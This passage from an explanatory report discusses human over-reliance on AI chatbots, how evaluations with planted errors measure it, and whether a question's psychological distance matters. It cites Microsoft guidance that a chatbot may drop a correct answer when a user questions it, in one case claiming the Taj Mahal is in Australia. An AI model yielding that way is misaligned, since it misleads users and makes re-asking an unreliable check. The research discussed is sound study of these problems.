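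A safer version would adjust the level of detail to the question but keep sources beside the claims in every answer, showing them more prominently when a mistake is more likely or would be more harmful. A 30-year-old asking about pension fees needs sources, such as the fund's own documents, at least as much as someone looking for a restaurant tonight does. Before adopting either version, a company could randomly show people summaries or links for both near and far questions, plant some errors, and count how many errors people catch.

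### How evaluations and guidance treat the type of question

Evaluations of over-reliance sometimes compare types of question, but the types differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of distance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's help with three tasks and measured how many reached the final work of 77 participants. Participants could check the answers using common sense in a quiz, the provided text in a summarizing task, and a web search in a trip-planning task. Those who copied and pasted heavily tended to over-rely on the chatbot more, and those who read the task carefully tended to do so less. But participants had a time limit and were told to use the chatbot, so the results may exaggerate how much people rely on one when they are free to choose.

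*Rel-A.I* (2024) proposes testing people's reliance on a model before each new release. According to Liu and colleagues, it examines how reliance varies with the field of knowledge. This is closer to what a test of distance needs, but a field such as geography includes questions about both the user's own street and the far side of the world.

How much over-reliance an evaluation finds also depends on who takes part. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert players worked with AI agents in a quiz competition. They were misled by wrong suggestions in only 1.5% of opportunities and missed correct ones in 3.7%. If distance doubled the rate of over-reliance to 3%, researchers would need about 1,500 independent decisions per group to detect the increase, more than the competition provided in total.

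*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends comparing how often people rely on answers with how often the answers are right, and tracking what people verify. It says the type of task affects reliance, but doesn't list distance as an influence. Its most relevant suggestion is to measure the results of advice and planning days or weeks later. This delay matters a great deal for questions about a distant trip, because a participant who accepts a wrong answer today may correct it next month.

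Guidance for companies is more general. A Microsoft checklist covers whether an interface explains what the AI can do, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often. Microsoft (2024) also warns that a chatbot may abandon a correct answer when a user questions it, and gives the example of one that changes its answer to say the Taj Mahal is in Australia. Asking the chatbot again is therefore an unreliable check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on them. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and not by how near the subject feels to the user.

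Researchers could add psychological distance to an existing evaluation with little extra work. In a trip-planning task with planted errors, for instance, they could give half the participants a departure date next week and the other half the same date a year later.
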